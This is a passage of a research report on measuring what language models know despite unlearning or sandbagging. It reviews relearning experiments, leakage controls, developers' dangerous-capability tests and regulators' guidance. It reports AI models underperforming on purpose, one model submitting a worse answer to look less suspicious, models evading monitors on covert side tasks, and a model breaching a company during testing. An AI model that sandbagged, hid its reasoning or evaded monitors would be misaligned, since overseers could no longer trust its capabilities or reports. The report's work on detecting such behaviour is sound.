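| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% (91%) | 25.9% | 31.6% (20%) |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% (64%) | 22.8% | 26.4% (4%) |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% (91%) | 25.9% | 30.9% (14%) |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. Most methods mainly change the few directions in which activations vary most, and those changes are easy to reverse. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

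$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

where σ*ₖ*² is how much the activations vary along direction *k*, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Brief SFT could therefore leave a change in such a direction almost untouched.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives a related explanation for why older unlearning methods fail. Making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France can also damage its general idea of what a capital is. In their experiment, this weakened the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much as its knowledge about Paris. Training on other capitals then repairs the general idea, which also restores the fact about Paris. On this account, the model's weights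 still contained the answer, even though the model was not deliberately hiding it.

It is harder to say whether the newer methods remove facts or hide them more thoroughly. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested a similar method on Llama-3.1-8B. Retraining raised the probability the model gave to correct WMDP biology answers only from 0.017 to 0.033. But they had chosen the method's settings to keep that probability low after this kind of retraining. The method may therefore do less well against other attacks, though the model also resisted solved examples in the prompt and an attack designed around the method.

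#### Facts hidden separately

Retraining on *T* works only if whatever suppresses *T* also suppresses *V*. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, their test might not recover the facts in *V*. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed that a milder version of this is possible. They divided WMDP into three groups, A, B and C. They first suppressed A while preserving B and C, then A and B while preserving C, and finally all three.

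When they used RMU in this way and retrained the model on questions from C, it scored 26% on A, almost exactly chance. When they retrained it on A instead, it scored 50% on C. The answers to A may well have remained in the weights, but training on C didn't recover them.

The form of the training data also mattered. When Qian and colleagues trained on plain text about C instead of questions, the score on A rose to 36%. Training on text about B gave 44%, compared with 31% for questions about B. An assessor who gets a low score after training on questions could try text too, though text is more likely to teach the model something useful for the test.

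### Checking for leakage

The design depends on *T* revealing nothing about *V*. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by taking a copy of the model that had never seen any of them and training it on *T*. Its highest score on *V* was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. As expected with random birthdays, training on some of them taught the model little or nothing about the others.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a case where seemingly independent facts were related. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions from TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. But after fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on the others.

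Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the dataset. For instance, the right options might differ in style from the wrong ones, and a model could learn to recognise the difference. Whatever the cause, the result means an assessor needs to check each exam for leakage, even if its questions concern different people, substances or events.

Scoring the answers in two ways can help. Feng and colleagues scored models by which answer letter they gave the highest probability, and separately by which option's full text they gave the highest probability. After fine-tuning, unlearned models usually regained the original letter score on WMDP biology, but not the original full-text score. If only the letter score rises, the model may have become better at choosing among options without recovering as much knowledge as the score suggests.

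Prompts can leak answers too. Researchers sometimes use a computer search to find a string of tokens that restores unlearned answers when placed before a question. One such string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, enough to hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues calculate that encoding the answers needed for the resulting score would require about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them. To test whether a string can supply answers, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the exam itself and used that copy to search for a string. Adding the string before the questions raised the score of the original model, which had not been trained on the exam, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

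One recommendation is that evaluators report and limit how much information they put into a model. For SFT on answer letters, the amount is easy to calculate, at 2 bits per question. It is less clear how much of that information helps with the test, so an empirical check is still necessary.

### Choosing the settings on separate questions

Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded the score after each of six epochs. They reported the result with the highest accuracy on *V*, so luck may have raised it, as it may have in the auditing contest.

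A score near 50% on two test sets of 157 questions each has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If all 36 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 6 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since the errors of related runs aren't independent. Much of it should also cancel in the recovery rate if the original model's score was selected the same way, but it doesn't cancel when an assessor reports a fine-tuned score alone.

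The same reasoning makes the leakage check more reassuring. If Deeb and Roger tried the same settings there, the best of 36 independent scores from a model that only guessed would be about 30%, which is close to their maximum of 31.2%.

A third set of questions solves the problem. The assessor trains on *T*, chooses the learning rate and number of epochs on a selection set *S*, and tests once on *V*, so a lucky choice of settings doesn't inflate the score on *V*. Sondej and Yang similarly reserved 20% of their WMDP questions for development and reported results only on the rest. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store facts as networks of linked items, picks the settings that recover the most on one half of its data and repeats the runs with new random seeds.

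On a short exam, rotating the groups can still provide all three sets. If WMDP's chemistry questions were split into ten groups of about 41, each run would train on eight groups, choose the settings on the ninth and test on the tenth. Scores on only 41 questions are noisy, so a run could choose poor settings and make the fine-tuned score too low. Averaging the selection scores over several runs before fixing the settings would help, but only if the questions in *V* stay out of that average.

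### Subtracting what a reference model learns

Even with a clean split between training and test questions, fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the exam format or general tricks. An assessor can estimate this effect by giving the same training to a reference model known never to have learned the tested facts.

In an invented example, models answer 200 four-option test questions. Correcting each score for guessing gives an estimate of the share of answers each model knows.

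| Model | Score before SFT | Score after SFT | Share known before | Share known after | Gain in share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 35% | 60% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 33.3 points |
| Reference model | 26% | 32% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 8.0 points |

The reference model had no hidden knowledge to reveal, so its gain of 8.0 points must come from the training. If the training had the same effect on the tested model, hidden knowledge accounts for the remaining

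$$33.3 - 8.0 = 25.3 \text{ points}$$

The sampling error is large. On 200 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of about 6.8 points. The estimate combines four scores, and correcting for guessing enlarges their errors by a third. The result is about 25 points, with a margin of 17 if the errors were independent, so the true figure could be from 8 to 43.

The assessor can narrow this range by comparing the answers to each question before and after training. Suppose the tested model gained 60 correct answers and lost 10, while the reference model gained 32 and lost 20. In points, the standard error of each change in score is

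$$100 \times \frac{\sqrt{g + l - (g-l)^2/n}}{n}$$

where *g* is the number of answers gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the number of questions. This gives 3.8 points for the tested model and 3.6 for the reference. Together, after correcting for guessing, they give a margin of about 14 points, so the estimate runs from roughly 12 to 39. Neither margin includes differences between training runs, which the assessor can measure only by repeating the training with other seeds and other splits.

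The subtraction gives a best estimate that the tested model knew about 39% of the answers (13.3% plus 25.3%). This estimate is less suitable as an upper bound because the two models may respond differently to training. A weak reference model might gain more from practice with the format than a strong model would. Subtracting its gain would then underestimate what the tested model knew, so the full 46.7% is a safer upper bound.

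#### Finding a reference model

A good reference model matches the tested model in size, training and general ability, and differs only in whether its training data included the facts being tested. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning against a model retrained without the data, because a model can seem to have forgotten something that its internal representations still contain. *When Forgotten Facts Return* also compares the unlearned model with a reference model, at the same point in training.

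A matched reference rarely exists, because retraining a frontier model from scratch for this comparison would be extremely expensive. For biology, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could be a substitute, but they have only 6.9 billion parameters. A frontier model could infer more than they could from the same training questions, and the assessor would then mistake some of what it learned during fine-tuning for knowledge it already had.

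Removing the facts from the training data is also difficult. WMDP comes with collections of documents that its questions supposedly draw on. *SHRED* (2026) compared those documents with the correct answers and found a shared keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidences. A model trained without those documents could still learn many of the answers elsewhere, so its performance wouldn't reliably show how a model without the facts would do.

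If no reference model is available, an assessor can use invented facts as a control for the tested model. Question writers could make up compounds, give them random properties, and write questions about them in the same format as the real exam. The assessor would train one copy of the model on half of these questions and test it on the other half. Any gain on the second half would come from the format, test-taking tricks or chance, because nobody could have known the answers. This method can't measure how much the model infers from related facts in real chemistry, so it would probably underestimate the effect of training.

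### Training on text without the answers

Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to train on text unrelated to the exam. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU and LLMU to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP from two open models. LLMU raises the loss on the text to forget while keeping the model's behaviour on other text close to the original. They then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The table shows the biology scores.

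| Model | Method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The cybersecurity scores also returned to within about a point of the originals. These results come from 1,000 training steps, but in most cases 100 were enough to restore performance. The scores after unlearning were very low partly because the models often failed to choose an option. When the Llama model treated with LLMU did choose one, it was right 59.4% of the time.

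Feng and colleagues cite an even smaller intervention by Łucki and colleagues. Zephyr-7B originally scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. Its score fell to 29.9% after RMU, then rose to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five examples from the data it was supposed to retain.

A large rise in a model's score after training on unrelated text is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* gained nothing from similar training. An assessor can check for such a rise before training the model on any exam questions.

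If the score doesn't rise, that is much weaker evidence. Web pages may not trigger whatever is lowering the score, just as reasoning puzzles didn't activate Oak's lock in the auditing contest.

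## What developers have done

Developers have published few tests of this kind. More often, they give tools and carefully written prompts to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and report its best score. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay from about 2025, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers should also train and test a version of the model for each dangerous task. At the time, the writer knew of only one company that had promised this, OpenAI, and found limited evidence that it had kept the promise.

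The table lists the best-documented cases, latest first, and shows whether the testers only removed refusals, trained the model on related tasks, or did no training for the test.

| Model | Subject of the test | What the testers did | Kind of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Simulated influence campaigns | Used a helpful-only version | Refusal removal only |
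| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Biology | Used helpful-only versions, tools and refined prompts | Refusal removal only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Secret side tasks | Refined the prompts and tried a version trained to refuse less | Refusal removal only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Keeping a password secret | Questioned the model over long conversations | No training for the test |
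| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Biology | Reinforcement learning with a web browser | Training on related tasks |
| gpt-oss-120b | Cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on hacking puzzles | Training on related tasks |
| Three rival open models, tested by OpenAI (August 2025) | Biology | Got round refusals with prompts and repeated sampling | No training for the test |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 (2024) | Dangerous capabilities | Used an earlier Claude model's answers as demonstrations | Training on related tasks |

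### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help a better-equipped team make novel weapons with the potential for far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about that model, "with some uncertainty".

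A falsely low score matters more at the second threshold, CB-2, because the judgement there depends on the models falling short of it. At the first threshold, learning that a model knows more about known weapons might change little, because Anthropic already applies biological safeguards to the general-release versions of these models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how testers looked for the model's best performance. They ran automated biology tests on several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and on a helpful-only version, and used the highest score on each test to estimate the upper limit of the model's capability. They also gave the models tools, let them reason at length in most tests, and rewrote the prompts after studying failures. The description of these methods doesn't mention training the models on the test tasks.

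An upper bound estimated this way accounts for refusals, poor prompts and a weak snapshot, but it could miss facts that a model withholds whatever the prompt. Mythos Preview scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the screening of synthesis orders, even though it was much more capable overall. The lower score could be due to chance, a real weakness or deliberate underperformance, and better prompts alone may not reveal which. Anthropic also acknowledges that oversights it found late in its evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

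Even so, Anthropic would have learned little about CB-2 from a fine-tuned exam score. It based its conclusion mainly on expert probing of the model and on trials in which biologists with PhDs worked out catastrophic scenarios. Every plan produced by a trial participant or by a model working alone had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. The model was good at combining published knowledge, but it over-complicated its designs and was poor at judging which plans were feasible. Training it on a few hundred answer letters would not test whether it was hiding better judgement.

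Anthropic has also changed the policy behind these tests. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required it to decide which "AI Safety Level" of protection each model needed, so it described tests by whether they could rule a dangerous capability in or out. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the necessary safeguards. An upper bound is most needed for ruling a capability out, so an exact bound is now less important for some decisions.

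A developer's decisions are also harder to check if it hasn't set a limit in advance, because outsiders have nothing to compare even a well-measured ceiling with. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the work of expert teams without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

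### Anthropic's tests of covert abilities

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic did no fine-tuning-based elicitation for "most of these evaluations". The statement refers to evaluations of whether a model can act covertly, which are separate from the biology tests, though some readers took it as an admission that Anthropic does no fine-tuning in any of its evaluations. One related test did use fine-tuning, to check whether the model hides information in the wording of its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems, so it was probably not hiding information in its reasoning on those problems.

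In one of the covert tests, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic searched for prompts that would raise this rate but found none that improved it significantly. It then tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse than the main model.

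These checks make refusal an unlikely explanation for the low score. But Anthropic states that it cannot rule out sandbagging on these tests, because it did no task-specific fine-tuning and the model could probably recognize them as tests.

Anthropic has a good reason not to use the obvious method, which is to train the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning and reward it whenever the monitor notices nothing. Anthropic expects this to produce "unrealistic overperformance", because the model would get better at hiding its reasoning through practice. An assessor can't split secrecy into separate parts the way they can split an exam into separate facts. Anthropic suggests instead training a hidden goal into the model, then measuring how well it keeps the secret during ordinary use, when the prompt contains neither the secret nor any sign of a test.

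For now, Anthropic relies partly on indirect evidence. Scores on the side-task tests rose at a plausible rate from one model generation to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to match that trend without revealing its plan. But Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor on two other covert tests. In one transcript from an AI research test, it deliberately submitted a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained only moderately confident that sandbagging had not distorted its results.

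In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still listed as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the report says a model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly in a test of deception, or because it wants to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Fine-tuning on correct answers would penalise underperformance in either case.

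Anthropic used demonstrations in its 2024 assessment of Claude 3, but they came from an earlier Claude model. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, weak demonstrations of this kind often left locked models performing well below their real ability.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI went much further before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used what they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This refusal rate reveals little about the worst case, because a determined attacker can retrain the model.

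The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model of the same quality from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so they were probably at least as skilled as most real attackers. They focused on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested a nearly finished version at its highest reasoning setting.

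An extra stage of reinforcement learning first brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions. For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser as it reasoned. The training data included:

- public biology and chemistry questions, among them the WMDP questions that other developers use as a test;
- OpenAI's own questions on chemistry and practical laboratory knowledge;
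- laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's o3 model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find;
- browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

The protocols with planted errors targeted the skill on which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have, which Wallace and colleagues consider helpful for estimating an upper bound on what novices could achieve.

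They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
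|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

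Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on the long written answers, where the released version scores zero because it refuses. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training on that skill. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

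Some of these comparisons are imprecise because the tests are small. The test on unpublished protocols has 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. One of the SecureBio tests has 101 questions, which gives a margin of about 10 points. Comparing models on the same questions and averaging over several tests both reduce the error, but a lead of 3 to 5 points is still modest.

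#### Rivals without the same training

The researchers did not give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning, because they lacked the capacity to train every model. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at worst. Let *D* be a model's score without this training and *F* its score after it. The study's question was how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available, which on any one test is at most

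$$F_{\text{gpt-oss}} - F_{\text{rival}} \;\leq\; F_{\text{gpt-oss}} - D_{\text{rival}}$$

as long as the training doesn't lower the rival's score. OpenAI measured the right-hand side, so its comparison tends to exaggerate the added danger. That is the safer direction for a release decision. It is a poor way to rank the models, however, because training the rivals might have raised their scores as much or more.

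The calculation also assumes that *F* for gpt-oss is close to the most an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons it could be too low, including small training sets and simple tools. They also warn against looking only at the danger each release adds, because a series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without advancing the frontier, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the model.

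#### A bound on assisted performance

The final biology scores estimate what someone could do with the trained model and a browser. They are not an upper bound on the facts in the model's weights, because the model can use the browser to look up facts it never learned, and reinforcement learning can improve its searching as well as its reasoning. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

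They suggest that the study may also have missed some danger that depends on knowledge. Many harmful capabilities come from combining facts about the world, so further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped an attacker more than reinforcement learning did.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving a subject's data evidently doesn't keep a model from learning the facts, unlike the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

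#### The brief trial of supervised fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues tried SFT only in cybersecurity, and their main experiment in that area used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites with published solutions to keep the model from copying them.

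Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. In a harder test on simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals brought no benefit because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The browser helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from managing time poorly, misusing tools and giving up too early.

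For the SFT trial, the researchers had a precursor of o3 attempt training challenges and kept its successful solutions as demonstrations. Training gpt-oss on these did not improve it. The researchers then had gpt-oss reword the demonstrations, in case the other model's style was the problem, but training on the reworded versions did not help either.

The trial is weak evidence about SFT on a knowledge exam, where the target can be a single letter instead of a long series of commands. It does support OpenAI's choice of reinforcement learning for a reasoning model that uses tools.

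An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the percentage of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for later attempts repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that solving 75% of the challenges would take 367 attempts at each. Someone searching for flaws in downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system. Even after training, a score from one attempt is therefore not an upper bound for every attacker.

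### Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek

Much less is public about other developers. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight companies as of June 2025 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

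About 80% of Google DeepMind's biology tests were automatically marked question sets, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Such question sets are the easiest tests to combine with SFT. Fine-tuning may add little on the older sets because models were already close to full marks on two of the three most common, WMDP and LAB-Bench. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception, and expert virologists average 22.1% on it even with internet access. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about real danger.

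They also found that developers often didn't report what kinds of elicitation they had used or whether it was sufficient. Secrecy about dangerous details can't fully explain this, since developers can name an elicitation method without revealing anything hazardous. When the former OpenAI employee compared the companies' commitments, neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had promised to test versions of their models trained for a dangerous task. Meta's more recent report on its Code World Model does give the number of refusals.

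Ho and Berg knew of no public information on whether DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had tested for biological risk. The same was true of Alibaba, Mistral and xAI. Outsiders have done some testing. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio tested DeepSeek R1-0528, but without the malicious fine-tuning they used on gpt-oss.

### Whether developers test too little

Even tests with refusals removed were uncommon in early 2025. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safety measures, and that their results were often too vague to inform policy. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of that paper, describes OpenAI's o1 report as the most transparent of those compared.

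In a comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, someone whose team had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 recalled warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. Colleagues had agreed that it would be included eventually, but almost three years later it was still not the norm. The warning goes too far, because a high score without fine-tuning still reveals a dangerous capability. It is a fairer criticism of how developers take reassurance from low scores.

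Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist when the developer releases it, because users later build better tools around it. The essay's author agreed that tools matter but replied that some companies already have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test those either. Developers sometimes provide a stronger version for testing than the one they release. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one.

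Cost is a more serious obstacle. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who evaluate frontier models are struggling with the pace of development and soaring computing costs. A campaign like OpenAI's, with a budget in the millions, is hard to repeat for every model and danger. But the expense comes mainly from long reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, and brief SFT on a few hundred exam questions would cost very little by comparison.

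Developers can also argue that helpful-only models are enough. The gpt-oss results partly support this argument, because removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology. However, nobody had reason to think that gpt-oss was sandbagging. Removing refusals may leave any other reason for underperforming in place, and Anthropic's caution about its own covert tests illustrates this limit.

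A more technical objection is that SFT can damage how a reasoning model thinks. Wallace and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning largely preserved gpt-oss's reasoning. But a developer who only wants an upper bound can tolerate some damage to a separate copy, because the original's score still counts if it is higher. Developers also don't train the released model on the fine-tuning questions, so they can reuse the test for later versions.

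Making a model as dangerous as possible is itself risky. OpenAI did not release the weights of its fine-tuned gpt-oss and described the training only in outline. Axios notes that OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A copy fine-tuned only to choose letters on multiple-choice questions is much less worrying than an agent trained to hack. But it may still answer dangerous questions more readily than the original, so the developer has to guard it as closely as a helpful-only model.

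## What government testers and regulators do and ask for

Governments recommend fine-tuning more clearly than they require it or report doing it. Voluntary American guidance advises developers to fine-tune models for dangerous-capability tests. A European code commits its signatories to thorough elicitation, with fine-tuning as one example. There is little public evidence that any government institute has fine-tuned a named frontier model to find out what it knows.

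### American advice to developers

The most direct recommendation comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its draft guidance on preventing harmful use of powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises developers to maximise a model's performance on dangerous-capability tests through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. It also advises them to avoid overlap between training and test data, and to measure any that remains. A developer who did both with a chemistry exam would be close to measuring a fine-tuned score, though related questions in the training data could still leak answers.

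The guidance is not legally binding. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page listed it as a second public draft, open for comment until 15 March 2025.

The institute suggests that developers consider starting with cheap automated tests and moving on to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. A false low score does the most damage at this first stage, because it can lead developers to stop testing. Multiple-choice exams usually belong to this stage.

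The advice on chemical and biological risks is less clear about fine-tuning. It lists ways to strengthen a model for testing, such as reference material, more time to reason and access to tools, but doesn't mention fine-tuning among them. Yet the same appendix includes fine-tuning on private data in what an attacker might be able to do. The list only gives examples, so the general recommendation still applies.

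Developers should also account for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's when they interpret a result. A developer who has only prompted an open model would therefore have to allow for the fine-tuning that others could do. The recommendation doesn't include a method for estimating that allowance, but a fine-tuned score is one way to do it.

### The UK institute's methods

The UK's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how its staff try to avoid underestimating models. They use prompts that help a model break down a task, give it tools such as a command line, and pick the best of several answers. They also use agent scaffolds and have several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

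None of these techniques changes the model's weights, so they could all miss a fact that the model withholds regardless of the prompt. The list isn't exhaustive, and the published method doesn't show whether the institute has ever fine-tuned a named frontier model for a knowledge test. The institute's checklist would suit such a test because it includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, properly handling differences between training and test data, and preventing leakage.

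The institute's researchers have gone further in a paper of their own. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, ten of whom work there, recommended that developers use on-distribution training to remove possible sandbagging. They offered this as a short-term measure and called for more research on whether training will remain effective. The recommendation doesn't commit the institute to fine-tuning the models it tests.

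The rules of their contest reflected the limits on outside testers. Some testers can't train a model, so the first phase banned training. Others can write only a few demonstrations by hand, so the rules later allowed only 16.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing a model again after a significant change, such as the launch of a fine-tuning service. An upper bound based only on what customers could get from the model by prompting might be too low once they can also fine-tune it.

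### Joint advice for outside testers

In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's joint advice for outside testers. It applies to multiple-choice exams and other tests that a computer can mark. Its elicitation advice covers prompts, reasoning effort, sampling settings and safeguards, but not fine-tuning. The document builds on draft NIST guidance on benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI requested comments on that draft until the end of March 2026.

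The network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test. Testers shouldn't look at the final questions while tuning. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set usually matters more.

Testers who follow this advice already have most of what they need for SFT. With WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, they would have about 286 to 326 for tuning. A few hundred were enough to unlock the locked models on MMLU, though testers would need to set aside some of the tuning questions to choose the learning rate and number of epochs. The final test would have 82 to 122 questions, so a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 9 to 11 points.

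The network warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and may detect one without saying so. Better prompts don't necessarily solve this problem, and the network's advice doesn't include fine-tuning, which is a gap for tests of dangerous knowledge. But much of the advice is for testers who want to compare models or predict how well one will work for a business, and they often don't need an upper bound.

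### What the European code asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as a way to help industry comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. The chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

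The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, summarises the rules on elicitation in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, prompts and more computing time for each answer.

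A signatory therefore doesn't have to fine-tune every model, but the case for doing so is stronger if it publishes the weights, because a test based only on prompts would hardly match what misusers can do. If it keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning, matching its users' abilities may require only good prompts and tools. It would still have to minimise deception by the model, and prompting a helpful-only version may not be enough for that, since a model can sandbag without refusing anything.

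The phrase "state of the art" is also open to dispute. A regulator could cite the contest by Taylor and colleagues, in which training on the test's own task worked when prompts failed. A company could reply that the sandbagging models were artificial and that the researchers called for more work on the method.

According to an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. A company is exempt if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a sandbagging model's low scores could make it look similar to a safer model and help to exempt it from the outside tests that might have revealed the sandbagging. Comparing fine-tuned scores would make this mistake less likely.

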